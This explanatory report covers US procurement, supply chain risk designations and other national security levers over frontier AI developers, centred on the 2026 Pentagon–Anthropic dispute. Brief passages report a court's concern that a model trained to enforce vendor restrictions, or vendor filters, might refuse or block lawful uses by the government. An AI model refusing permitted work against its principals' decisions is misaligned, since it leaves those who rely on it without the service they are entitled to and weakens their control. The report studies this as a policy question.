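# Government procurement and national security review as means of governing US frontier AI companies

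## The powers a government holds as buyer and as security reviewer

Besides making laws, the US government deals with frontier AI developers as a customer and as the body responsible for national security. These developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As a customer, the government can set conditions on what it buys. In its national security role, it can ask to test a model before release, refuse a supplier as a risk, restrict who may use a model, or threaten to compel a company to supply it. Congress has not passed a general statute on frontier models, so officials have relied on these older powers.

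The effectiveness of these powers depends on the government's leverage, meaning its ability to change a company's conduct because refusing would hurt the company more than complying. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) is the federal government's largest buyer of technology. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observed that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread well beyond military systems.

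### How a federal agency buys AI

An agency can get a model in three ways. It can contract with the developer. It can use a cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, that runs the model on servers with federal security approval. Or it can buy a larger system from a prime contractor, a firm that contracts directly with the government and, in this case, hires the developer as a subcontractor to supply the model.

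The Pentagon obtained Claude, Anthropic's family of models, by more than one of these routes, as described in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also ran on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the data-analysis company Palantir. The route can affect who negotiates the usage policy, the developer's own rules on what customers may do with its model. In a direct sale, Anthropic can bargain over those rules with the Pentagon. When the Pentagon uses Claude through Maven, a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic may set the terms, and the Pentagon may not be a party to it.

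The form of contract matters as much as the route. Most purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Agencies most commonly buy AI under Part 12 of the FAR, which covers goods and services already on the commercial market. Part 12 limits the government to terms customary in that market, so the starting point is the vendor's standard conditions, including its usage policy. An agency that wants wider rights has to ask for them and often has to pay. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, concludes that a supplier's limit on government use is a normal part of buying commercial products on commercial terms.

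Two common shortcuts leave an agency even less room to negotiate. Many agencies get AI as an added feature of software they already license, such as Microsoft Copilot, and cannot change the AI terms without reopening the whole licence. Others order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates with commercial firms for use across government. These agencies inherit GSA's terms and can do little to change them. Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies the most freedom to negotiate their own terms, but it is slow, and they often avoid it for AI.

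The Pentagon made its large AI agreements of July 2025 outside the FAR, as "other transactions", a form of agreement for research, prototypes and some production in which the parties negotiate nearly everything. AI firms tend to like these agreements. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms and found that they see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law, and that they favour agreements that are flexible, negotiable and quick to conclude.

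That flexibility has a drawback when the parties disagree. Under a FAR contract the government, unlike a private buyer, can order changes and can end the contract for its own convenience, without any fault by the contractor. In return, the Contract Disputes Act gives the contractor a procedure for claims, though the contractor must usually keep performing in the meantime, and the remedy is usually money. As Tillipman points out, that Act does not apply to other transactions. A developer that wants a dispute procedure or a right to withdraw has to negotiate it beforehand.

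### Refusing to buy, barring contractors and restricting sales

When an agency stops buying from a company, others can still use the company's product. Even a company excluded from government work can sell to the public. Restricting those sales would take a separate decision under separate law.

Refusing to buy affects only the government's own spending. An agency can let a contract lapse or terminate it without finding that the supplier is dangerous. The government goes further when it bars prime contractors from using a product in their work for an agency. It usually does this through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Restricting sales to any buyer requires a law that governs the trade itself, such as export control, because neither the government's budget nor its exclusion statutes cover software that a hospital or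 bank buys privately.

The announcements about Anthropic on February 27, 2026 mixed these powers together. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, which is a refusal to buy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, which bars contractors. But Hegseth also declared that no firm doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). As worded, that covered private dealings unconnected to defence. A federal judge in California struck the directive down on August 27.

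The exclusion still in force in November 2026 is narrower, covering the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' defence work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Earlier in the litigation, Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) noted that the government had issued no general exclusion order and no government-wide instructions to carry out Trump's post. Individual agencies had acted on the post anyway. The clear case of a restriction on sales is the Commerce Department's June order that Anthropic keep two models from all foreign nationals, whoever they worked for.

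### Five levers in order of severity

The government's powers over a developer can be ranked by how much of the company's business they affect. A contract condition affects only the sale it applies to. Pre-release review, in which the government tests or gets access to a model before the developer offers it to the public, affects the product that every customer will use. Exclusion cuts the developer off from a set of customers, and a release restriction cuts it off from people who have no dealings with the government. Compulsion takes away the company's choice whether to supply. Ranking the powers by legal force gives a different order, because pre-release review is currently voluntary and so the weakest of the five in law.

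The review framework comes from an executive order of June 2, 2026. According to *Harden It or Ship It?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ward & Berry, the order disclaims any licensing regime and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set.

The government's power to exclude a company comes from two provisions of the U.S. Code. The head of any executive agency can use *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, or Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713), which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, or Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252), gives the Pentagon its own power over certain systems. A company notified of an exclusion under FASCSA has 60 days to petition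 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The government's power to compel companies comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president prioritise, direct and support private production for national defence. The administration threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but then, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, apparently dropped the threat in favour of designation.

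| Lever | Legal source | Who decides | Whom it binds | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | The contract, under the FAR or the authority for other transactions | Agency and company, by agreement | The parties, and subcontractors where the prime contractor passes the terms on | FAR contract: after the fact, usually for money. Other transaction: largely as the parties agreed (Tillipman) |
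| Pre-release review | Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 | Officials set the threshold; the developer chooses whether to take part | No one, unless the developer agrees | Little to review while participation is voluntary |
| Exclusion | Section 4713; Section 3252 | Head of the agency; for Section 3252, the Pentagon | The agency's purchases within the statute, and contractors in that work | Section 4713: petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey). Section 3252: a district court set aside the 2026 designation (Congressional Research Service) |
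| Release restriction | Export control law | Commerce Department | The developer, and through it the users whom the order covers | Narrow: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the ordinary law on review of agencies |
| Compulsion | Defense Production Act | The president, or officials with delegated power | The company that receives the order | Untested on the terms of an AI developer |

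Officials combine these powers. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract condition that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Pentagon turned to exclusion. Anthropic calls that retaliation, while the Pentagon defends it as a security measure. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that two of three judges accepted the argument that a company willing to enforce its restrictions through model training might leave a critical defence system unable to act as commanders expect.

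Voluntary review could similarly become a requirement in practice. Ward & Berry expect that if a later incident raises doubts about a model's safety, a developer that declined review will face questions from customers and contracting officials.

### Why officials govern through contracts, and the objection to it

The most obvious reason to govern AI companies through procurement is speed. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the all-lawful-uses clause in every contract for AI services within 180 days, and in February the Pentagon and OpenAI negotiated an agreement in a few days. Congress didn't have to pass a bill, because agencies already have the authority to buy, negotiate terms and refuse a deal.

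A buyer can also influence the technology more directly than a legislature can, by writing a test, a security control or a design requirement into the specification and rejecting a product that fails. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) bases its argument on this influence. The Geneva Conventions' first protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, which determines whether forces may lawfully use a capability, while procurement can influence how engineers design it.

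Tillipman calls the American version of this "regulation by contract" and thinks it profoundly inadequate, because a contract binds only those who sign it and involves no prior public deliberation. Her example is the OpenAI agreement. The company published extracts but not the full text, and didn't say what kind of contract it was. After a backlash from users and technology workers, its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the social network X to post amended language on domestic surveillance. The public learned of this limit on military surveillance from his post.

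Such terms also depend on who is in charge. A second Lawfare analysis argued that if one developer insists on its terms, the government will get unconstrained AI from another, and that only legislation outlasts a change of supplier or president. The government's own demands are no more durable. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Contracts also need people to write and enforce them. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the federal acquisition workforce just as the Pentagon's strategy leaves more to that workforce's discretion.

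How much this matters depends on whom a contract term protects. An agency has good reason to enforce a term on the security or reliability of a product it uses. But a limit on surveillance protects people who never signed the contract and normally cannot sue to enforce it. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes still bind the government regardless of the contract, but the government interprets those laws first and often acts before anyone can object.

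The case for procurement assumes that agencies negotiate for tests, audit rights and access, but the commercial purchases they make most often give them the least room to do so. In Washington Technology, Tillipman argues that the more serious failure is that agencies lack the transparency, audit rights and data protections they need for themselves.

### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

Most of these dates come from the Congressional Research Service, and the dates for the D.C. Circuit case come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

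- July 2025: The Pentagon awards AI agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
- January 2026: Hegseth orders the all-lawful-uses clause into Pentagon AI contracts.
- February 27, 2026: Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation.
- March 4, 2026: The Pentagon notifies Anthropic of designations under Sections 3252 and 4713.
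- March 9, 2026: Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit.
- March 26, 2026: The California court temporarily blocks the Section 3252 designation and Trump's directive.
- April 8, 2026: The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the executive order on pre-release review.
- June 3, 2026: The Pentagon reaffirms its designation, as Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports.
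- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department restricts access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.
- June 30, 2026: The Commerce Department lifts the restriction.
- August 27, 2026: The California court sets aside the Section 3252 designation.
- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks for rehearing en banc, a reconsideration by all the court's active judges.
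- November 18, 2026: The government opposes rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).
- November 20, 2026: The petition is still pending when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) appears.

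## Measuring how far the companies and the government depend on each other

Officials can estimate their leverage over a supplier before they threaten to cut it off, and the supplier can make the same estimate. Officials also need to estimate what the government would lose by carrying out the threat. These estimates are rough because nobody knows in advance how other customers will react, but they often differ greatly from the stated value of the disputed contract.

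### Estimating what refusal would cost the company

The company's expected loss has two parts. If the government stops buying, the company loses the income from its own government contracts. It may also lose income from other customers who leave because of what the government did. For each group of customers, multiply the revenue that the group brings in by the chance that it leaves:

Expected loss = D + (p₁ × R₁) + (p₂ × R₂) + …

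D is annual revenue from direct government contracts, R is annual revenue from one group of customers, and p is the chance that the group leaves. If only part of a group is likely to leave, p can be the share of the group's revenue that the company expects to lose. The government has leverage if the total exceeds the cost of complying. A company that expects officials to back down, or a court to stop them, will reduce the total accordingly.

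For Anthropic in February 2026, D was small. Its Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, and its annualized revenue was roughly $14 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). If spending is even, the agreement is worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that revenue. Spending the full $200 million in one year would raise the share to about 1.4%.

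A contract's ceiling is the most an agency may spend. The agency may spend far less, so the ceiling should not be counted as revenue, though it often is. A better guide is the sum the agency has obligated, or legally committed, which the federal database USAspending lists for most contracts. Anthropic later told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

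The percentage also depends on the date of the revenue figure. Annualized revenue, or run rate, projects current sales over a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $19 billion by March 3, so the same $100 million fell from 1.1% of annualized revenue to 0.5% in about two months.

The Pentagon's hold over Anthropic came mostly through customers who also worked for the Pentagon. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, sets out what each designation required of them. Under Section 3252, government lawyers accepted that a contractor could still use a general licence for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a defence system. Under Section 4713, which reaches further, a contractor with the relevant clause in its contract may not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance"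 of the work. It must check for such use, report any it finds within three business days and submit a mitigation plan within ten. A firm with both defence and civilian business might find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere.

Lockheed Martin said within days of the announcements that it would look to other providers. It expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026). A customer that already uses several models can easily drop one, so it is likely to do so even where the law does not clearly require it.

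Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated in a court declaration that Anthropic could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon if they took the widest view of the ban. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of the declaration. The table below applies his range to the February run rate. The shares marked as assumed only illustrate the method.

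| Group | Annual revenue | Share lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, directly | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Contractors and other firms dependent on the Pentagon | $1.4 billion (assumed 10% of the total) | 50–100% (Rao) | $700 million to $1.4 billion |
| All other customers | $12.5 billion | 5% (assumed) | $625 million |
| Total | $14 billion | | About $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion |

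On these assumptions, the direct contract is only 5–7% of the expected loss, so an official who counted only the contract would have underestimated the threat at least fourteenfold. The table overstates the damage in one respect, because a company that loses customers also saves the cost of serving them. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But part of that spending goes to training new models, which costs the same when customers leave.

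Cloud hosts need separate treatment because the chance of losing them is small but the loss would be close to total. Claude runs largely on other firms' computers. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed about $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon Web Services, $44.9 billion to Microsoft Azure and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. All four also do business with the military, so Hegseth's order against any commercial activity with Anthropic, read literally, covered them. If there was a 1% chance that the order would stand and the hosts would obey it, then with $14 billion a year at stake, the expected annual loss would rise by $140 million, which is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth in a year.

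Anthropic depended on investors because it could not yet pay for its own growth. Rao told the court that the company had earned a little over $5 billion since it began selling commercially and had raised more than $60 billion from outside. He feared that losing customers would drive investors away, and that trouble raising money would then drive away more customers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) gave a similar figure for the amount at stake.

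One investor, the venture capital firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., did abandon an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Other investors more than replaced it. By October the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so as much as $80 billion arrived after Rao's declaration. The formula should count a lost investment as the extra cost of raising the money elsewhere, not at face value.

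### The cost of complying

The expected loss has to be compared with the burden of complying, which is harder to put in dollars. Compliance would have required almost no engineering work from Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's usage policy as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic objected that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

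A developer can benefit commercially from refusing the Pentagon. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care how the military uses their work. Axios reported that Pentagon officials thought Amodei had aimed his public refusal partly at Anthropic's own employees and at engineers in rival companies. Refusing can also bring in customers. During the standoff, Anthropic's main app reached the top of Apple's download charts, which The Decoder attributed to a surge of public support.

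Anthropic refused, and ten days after the deadline it told a court that it stood to lose billions. It may have valued the limits more than the money, or it may have expected the government to retreat or lose in court. The refusal doesn't show which, so even after a company has responded, officials cannot infer from its behaviour how much it would have lost by complying.

### Anthropic's claimed losses and its later revenue

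Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon. He estimated that the loss that year across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", allowing for how likely each customer was to read the ban more broadly. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* also reports his warning that the impact would be almost impossible to reverse if the government's actions stood.

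In September Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month later, the prospectus for its share sale said only that it "may experience material revenue losses". The gap is a reason to treat the September claim with caution, because a company asking a court for urgent relief has a reason to put the harm high, while one selling shares has to disclose its risks but has little reason to exaggerate them.

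Anthropic's revenue figures show no sign that customers left in large numbers. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, after the designation. Quartz reported that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February, to over 1,000. By September it was above 1,900.

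Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. He attributes the slowdown to users' dislike of several new Claude models, data-retention problems, a strong rival model from OpenAI and perhaps the season, but does not list the dispute with the Pentagon as a cause.

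None of this disproves the claim, because Anthropic could have grown quickly and still have grown less than it would have otherwise. A loss of $3 billion would be about 9% of the $33.1 billion it took in over those nine months, and could easily go unnoticed amid growth this fast. The California court had also blocked Hegseth's order and Trump's directive by March 26, so the widest reading of the ban, which accounts for most of Rao's larger figure, was officially in force for only a month.

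The figures do rule out the possibility that the pressure threatened the company's survival. A sharper test, for which Anthropic has the data, would compare growth in its sales to defence contractors with growth in its sales to similar firms that have no defence work. The comparison would still miss some costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes the company's warning that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, and a customer who negotiates better terms and stays would not be counted as a loss.

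### What the Pentagon stood to lose

Officials have to estimate the government's loss from switching suppliers as well as the company's. The government loses the difference in value between the product and its best available replacement for as long as the switch takes, and it also pays for the switch. If the government's loss is large, the company has reason to doubt a threat to switch.

In February 2026 the US government depended heavily on Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude model since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Google's and OpenAI's models handled general military tasks, but Claude was the only model approved for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to ITZine's *Пентагон исключил Anthropic из списка подрядчиков и откажется от Claude за полгода*, a report on a small Russian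 technology site. xAI had just won a contract to bring its Grok model onto those systems, but the experts ITZine cites doubted it could fully replace Claude.

In March, the Pentagon was still relying on Claude to support wartime operations in Iran, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Telegraph India's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a ‘supply-chain risk’*. When Hegseth announced the designation, he allowed up to six months for the changeover to avoid disrupting critical operations, according to Fortune (2026).

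The government's other moves suggest the same dependence. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply the model. Anthropic called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a security risk and the second that Claude was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

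The Pentagon can answer that dependence was the danger, because the more a commander relies on a model, the more harm the kind of failure that worried the D.C. Circuit's majority would do. On this view, the difficulty of switching to another model is a reason to start early.

### How long the switch took

Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on February 27, the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggests that some agencies acted before they knew how much they relied on Claude. On March 2, after announcing that it would disable Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

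The Pentagon needed much longer. On March 5 its chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In mid-June Fortune (2026) reported the department's claim that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The department's own count gave a workflow in a command system the same weight as one that drafts memos.

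In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". By then it had also removed Claude from Palantir's Maven system. The statement came about a month after the deadline, although use may have ended earlier. If use continued until then, the final third of the workflows took about as long as the first two-thirds.

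These dates cover a switch between suppliers that already worked with the Pentagon. Switching to a newcomer would take longer. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use.

The financial cost is harder to trace, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published what the removal cost or how many units sought exemptions from the 180-day limit. An official preparing a similar step could still estimate the cost from the number of systems that call the model, the staff hours needed to rebuild and retest each one, the price of the replacement, and how long the old and new models must both run. The estimate should also include the value lost because work is done less well in the meantime, which may be the largest item for a system that processes intelligence.

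### Several suppliers, or one better model

A buyer with several suppliers loses less when it drops one. On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised the company's concerns. Each of those vendors could also see that if it refused, it would lose its business to the others.

On classified networks, though, the Pentagon did not yet fully have the choice Hegseth described. In June the department announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". If it had approved two or three models for classified work before making the threat, it would have had more leverage and probably an easier exit. But having several suppliers doesn't help a buyer if they all insist on the same restriction.

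A supplier with a clearly better model can undo this advantage. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. According to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office soon began preparing rules to let agencies use it, and NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose designation under Section 4713 was still in force.

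The court took this collaboration as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A defender of the designation could reply that a tool for finding software flaws poses less risk than a model inside a targeting system. Either way, the agencies wanted Mythos's capabilities, and officials listened to Anthropic even though it had not given up its two exceptions. Anthropic's advantage would shrink once a rival released a comparable model.

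### How other developers' exposure differs

OpenAI, Google and xAI have Pentagon agreements as large as Anthropic's, but their exposure differs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so $100 million is well under 0.1% of its revenue. Google has more to lose through its cloud business, which serves agencies and their contractors. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and very little from federal sales.

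xAI is probably the most exposed of the group, because it belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites. SpaceX told its own investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business, according to Mint. A dispute over the terms for Grok could put launch contracts at risk that are worth far more than any AI agreement.

Developers also need approvals that do not appear in their sales figures. A company that builds data centres abroad, as OpenAI has planned to do in the United Arab Emirates, needs export licences for the most advanced chips. Building on federal land requires a lease, and classified work requires clearances. New power plants and transmission lines may need federal permits. The formula can include these approvals as delays, by multiplying the monthly revenue that the new capacity would earn by the number of months of delay and by the chance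 that the agency withholds approval.

Interrupted sales could also cost a company more than a government contract is worth. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company disabled them for all customers, and the restriction lasted 18 days. Anthropic was earning about $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models accounted for a tenth of its sales and customers did not switch to its other models, the interruption cost it roughly $230 million, more than the two-year ceiling of the Pentagon agreement.

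## Deciding what the military may do with a model it buys

The Pentagon and Anthropic split over two restrictions on use, but the parties to a military AI contract must also agree on who interprets the restrictions, whether the vendor may filter requests, who approves updates, whether the vendor can switch the model off, how much classified work it may see, and what ends the contract. These terms depend on each other. For example, a strict limit on surveillance does little if the vendor cannot find out that an analyst has broken it.

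Google faced a simpler version of the problem in 2018, when thousands of its employees signed a letter protesting its supply of image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon turned to other contractors. Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed a new Pentagon agreement that July. Anthropic in 2026 wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon without giving up its limits, so the exact terms mattered much more than they had for Google.

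### Permitted uses

From 2025 the Pentagon used Claude under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. The Congressional Research Service writes in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt that policy, except on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both exclusions applied even to legal uses. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic was content to continue under the existing contract and that the Pentagon asked for a change.

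The Department of War (2026) had set out the opposite approach in its AI strategy of January 9. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His 180-day deadline for putting the all-lawful-uses clause into contracts fell on July 8.

OpenAI accepted that principle and negotiated limits around it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract wording published with them is narrower. The Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The weapons restriction therefore doesn't apply where none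 of these requires human control.

The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this does not mean manual control and that a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. On a strict reading, OpenAI's clause may not cover such a weapon.

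OpenAI's better argument is that the agreement covers only models in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This limit does rule out using the model in a drone that must keep working after it loses its data link. It offers less protection against a connected system that uses a model in a data centre to choose among targets. OpenAI would depend on its filters and staff to notice such use.

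Anthropic's exclusion has a different weakness. It depends on the term "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what that means. A contract can avoid some of this argument by including its own definition. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Even this definition needs exceptions, because it covers defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react.

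Much less is known about the other developers' terms. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, but it doesn't name the companies or give the terms. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan, announced by Hegseth at SpaceX, to run xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. If officials followed the January strategy, the agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI allow any lawful use. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, but that doesn't show that the others received or wanted the same protections.

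### Who decides whether a use is lawful

The extracts OpenAI has published from its agreement with the Pentagon do not specify who would settle a disagreement about what the law permits. The Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first, and few outsiders could check their answer on classified work. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it, but termination is a drastic response to a single request of doubtful legality.

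The contract could name a government official and a company executive who must confer within a set number of days when they disagree about a military use of the model, and state whether that use continues in the meantime. The interim rule may matter more than the final decision, since an operation can end before the dispute is resolved. An "other transaction" agreement has no such procedure unless the parties write one in.

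The law or the Pentagon's policies may also change after a contract is signed. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen its terms. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), two founders of the legal-technology company Virgil Law, addressed that claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. It cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance terms refer to "applicable" directives. A court could read those words to mean the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model. An unpublished part of the contract may specify which version applies. A vendor that wants to keep later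 policy changes from applying can do so more safely by attaching copies of the current rules to the contract.

Pentagon policy can change quickly and without public notice. Hegseth's strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it, and allows that "completely autonomous systems" may become necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true because the doctrine concerns future systems, but a contract signed now may still be in force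 when those systems are in use.

### Filters, updates and the off switch

OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls that run around the model. It can run and update classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests, so it can block a request that its contract may not clearly forbid. Anthropic's contract had stricter terms but weaker technical controls, so the company could forbid a use that it had no technical means to block.

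Trump addressed this kind of control on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

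The words about approval may apply only to modifications, in which case a vendor may have no power to block use at all. Or they may apply to everything on the list, in which case a vendor can keep a filter that the government has approved. The White House fact sheet supports the second, more lenient reading, because it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

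An OpenAI classifier that wrongly blocks a lawful request prevents use of the system. OpenAI's discretion to update the classifier is also hard to reconcile with government approval of each material change. The Pentagon could accommodate both by approving categories of filter in advance and requiring notice when a change would block more requests.

Section 2(c) also concerns what a company is able to do, and a promise does not change that. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it off even if its contract forbids that. To prevent this, the Pentagon would need a copy of the model on computers that it or an approved host controls. Even then, it would depend on the developer for the next version, whose training worried the D.C. Circuit's majority.

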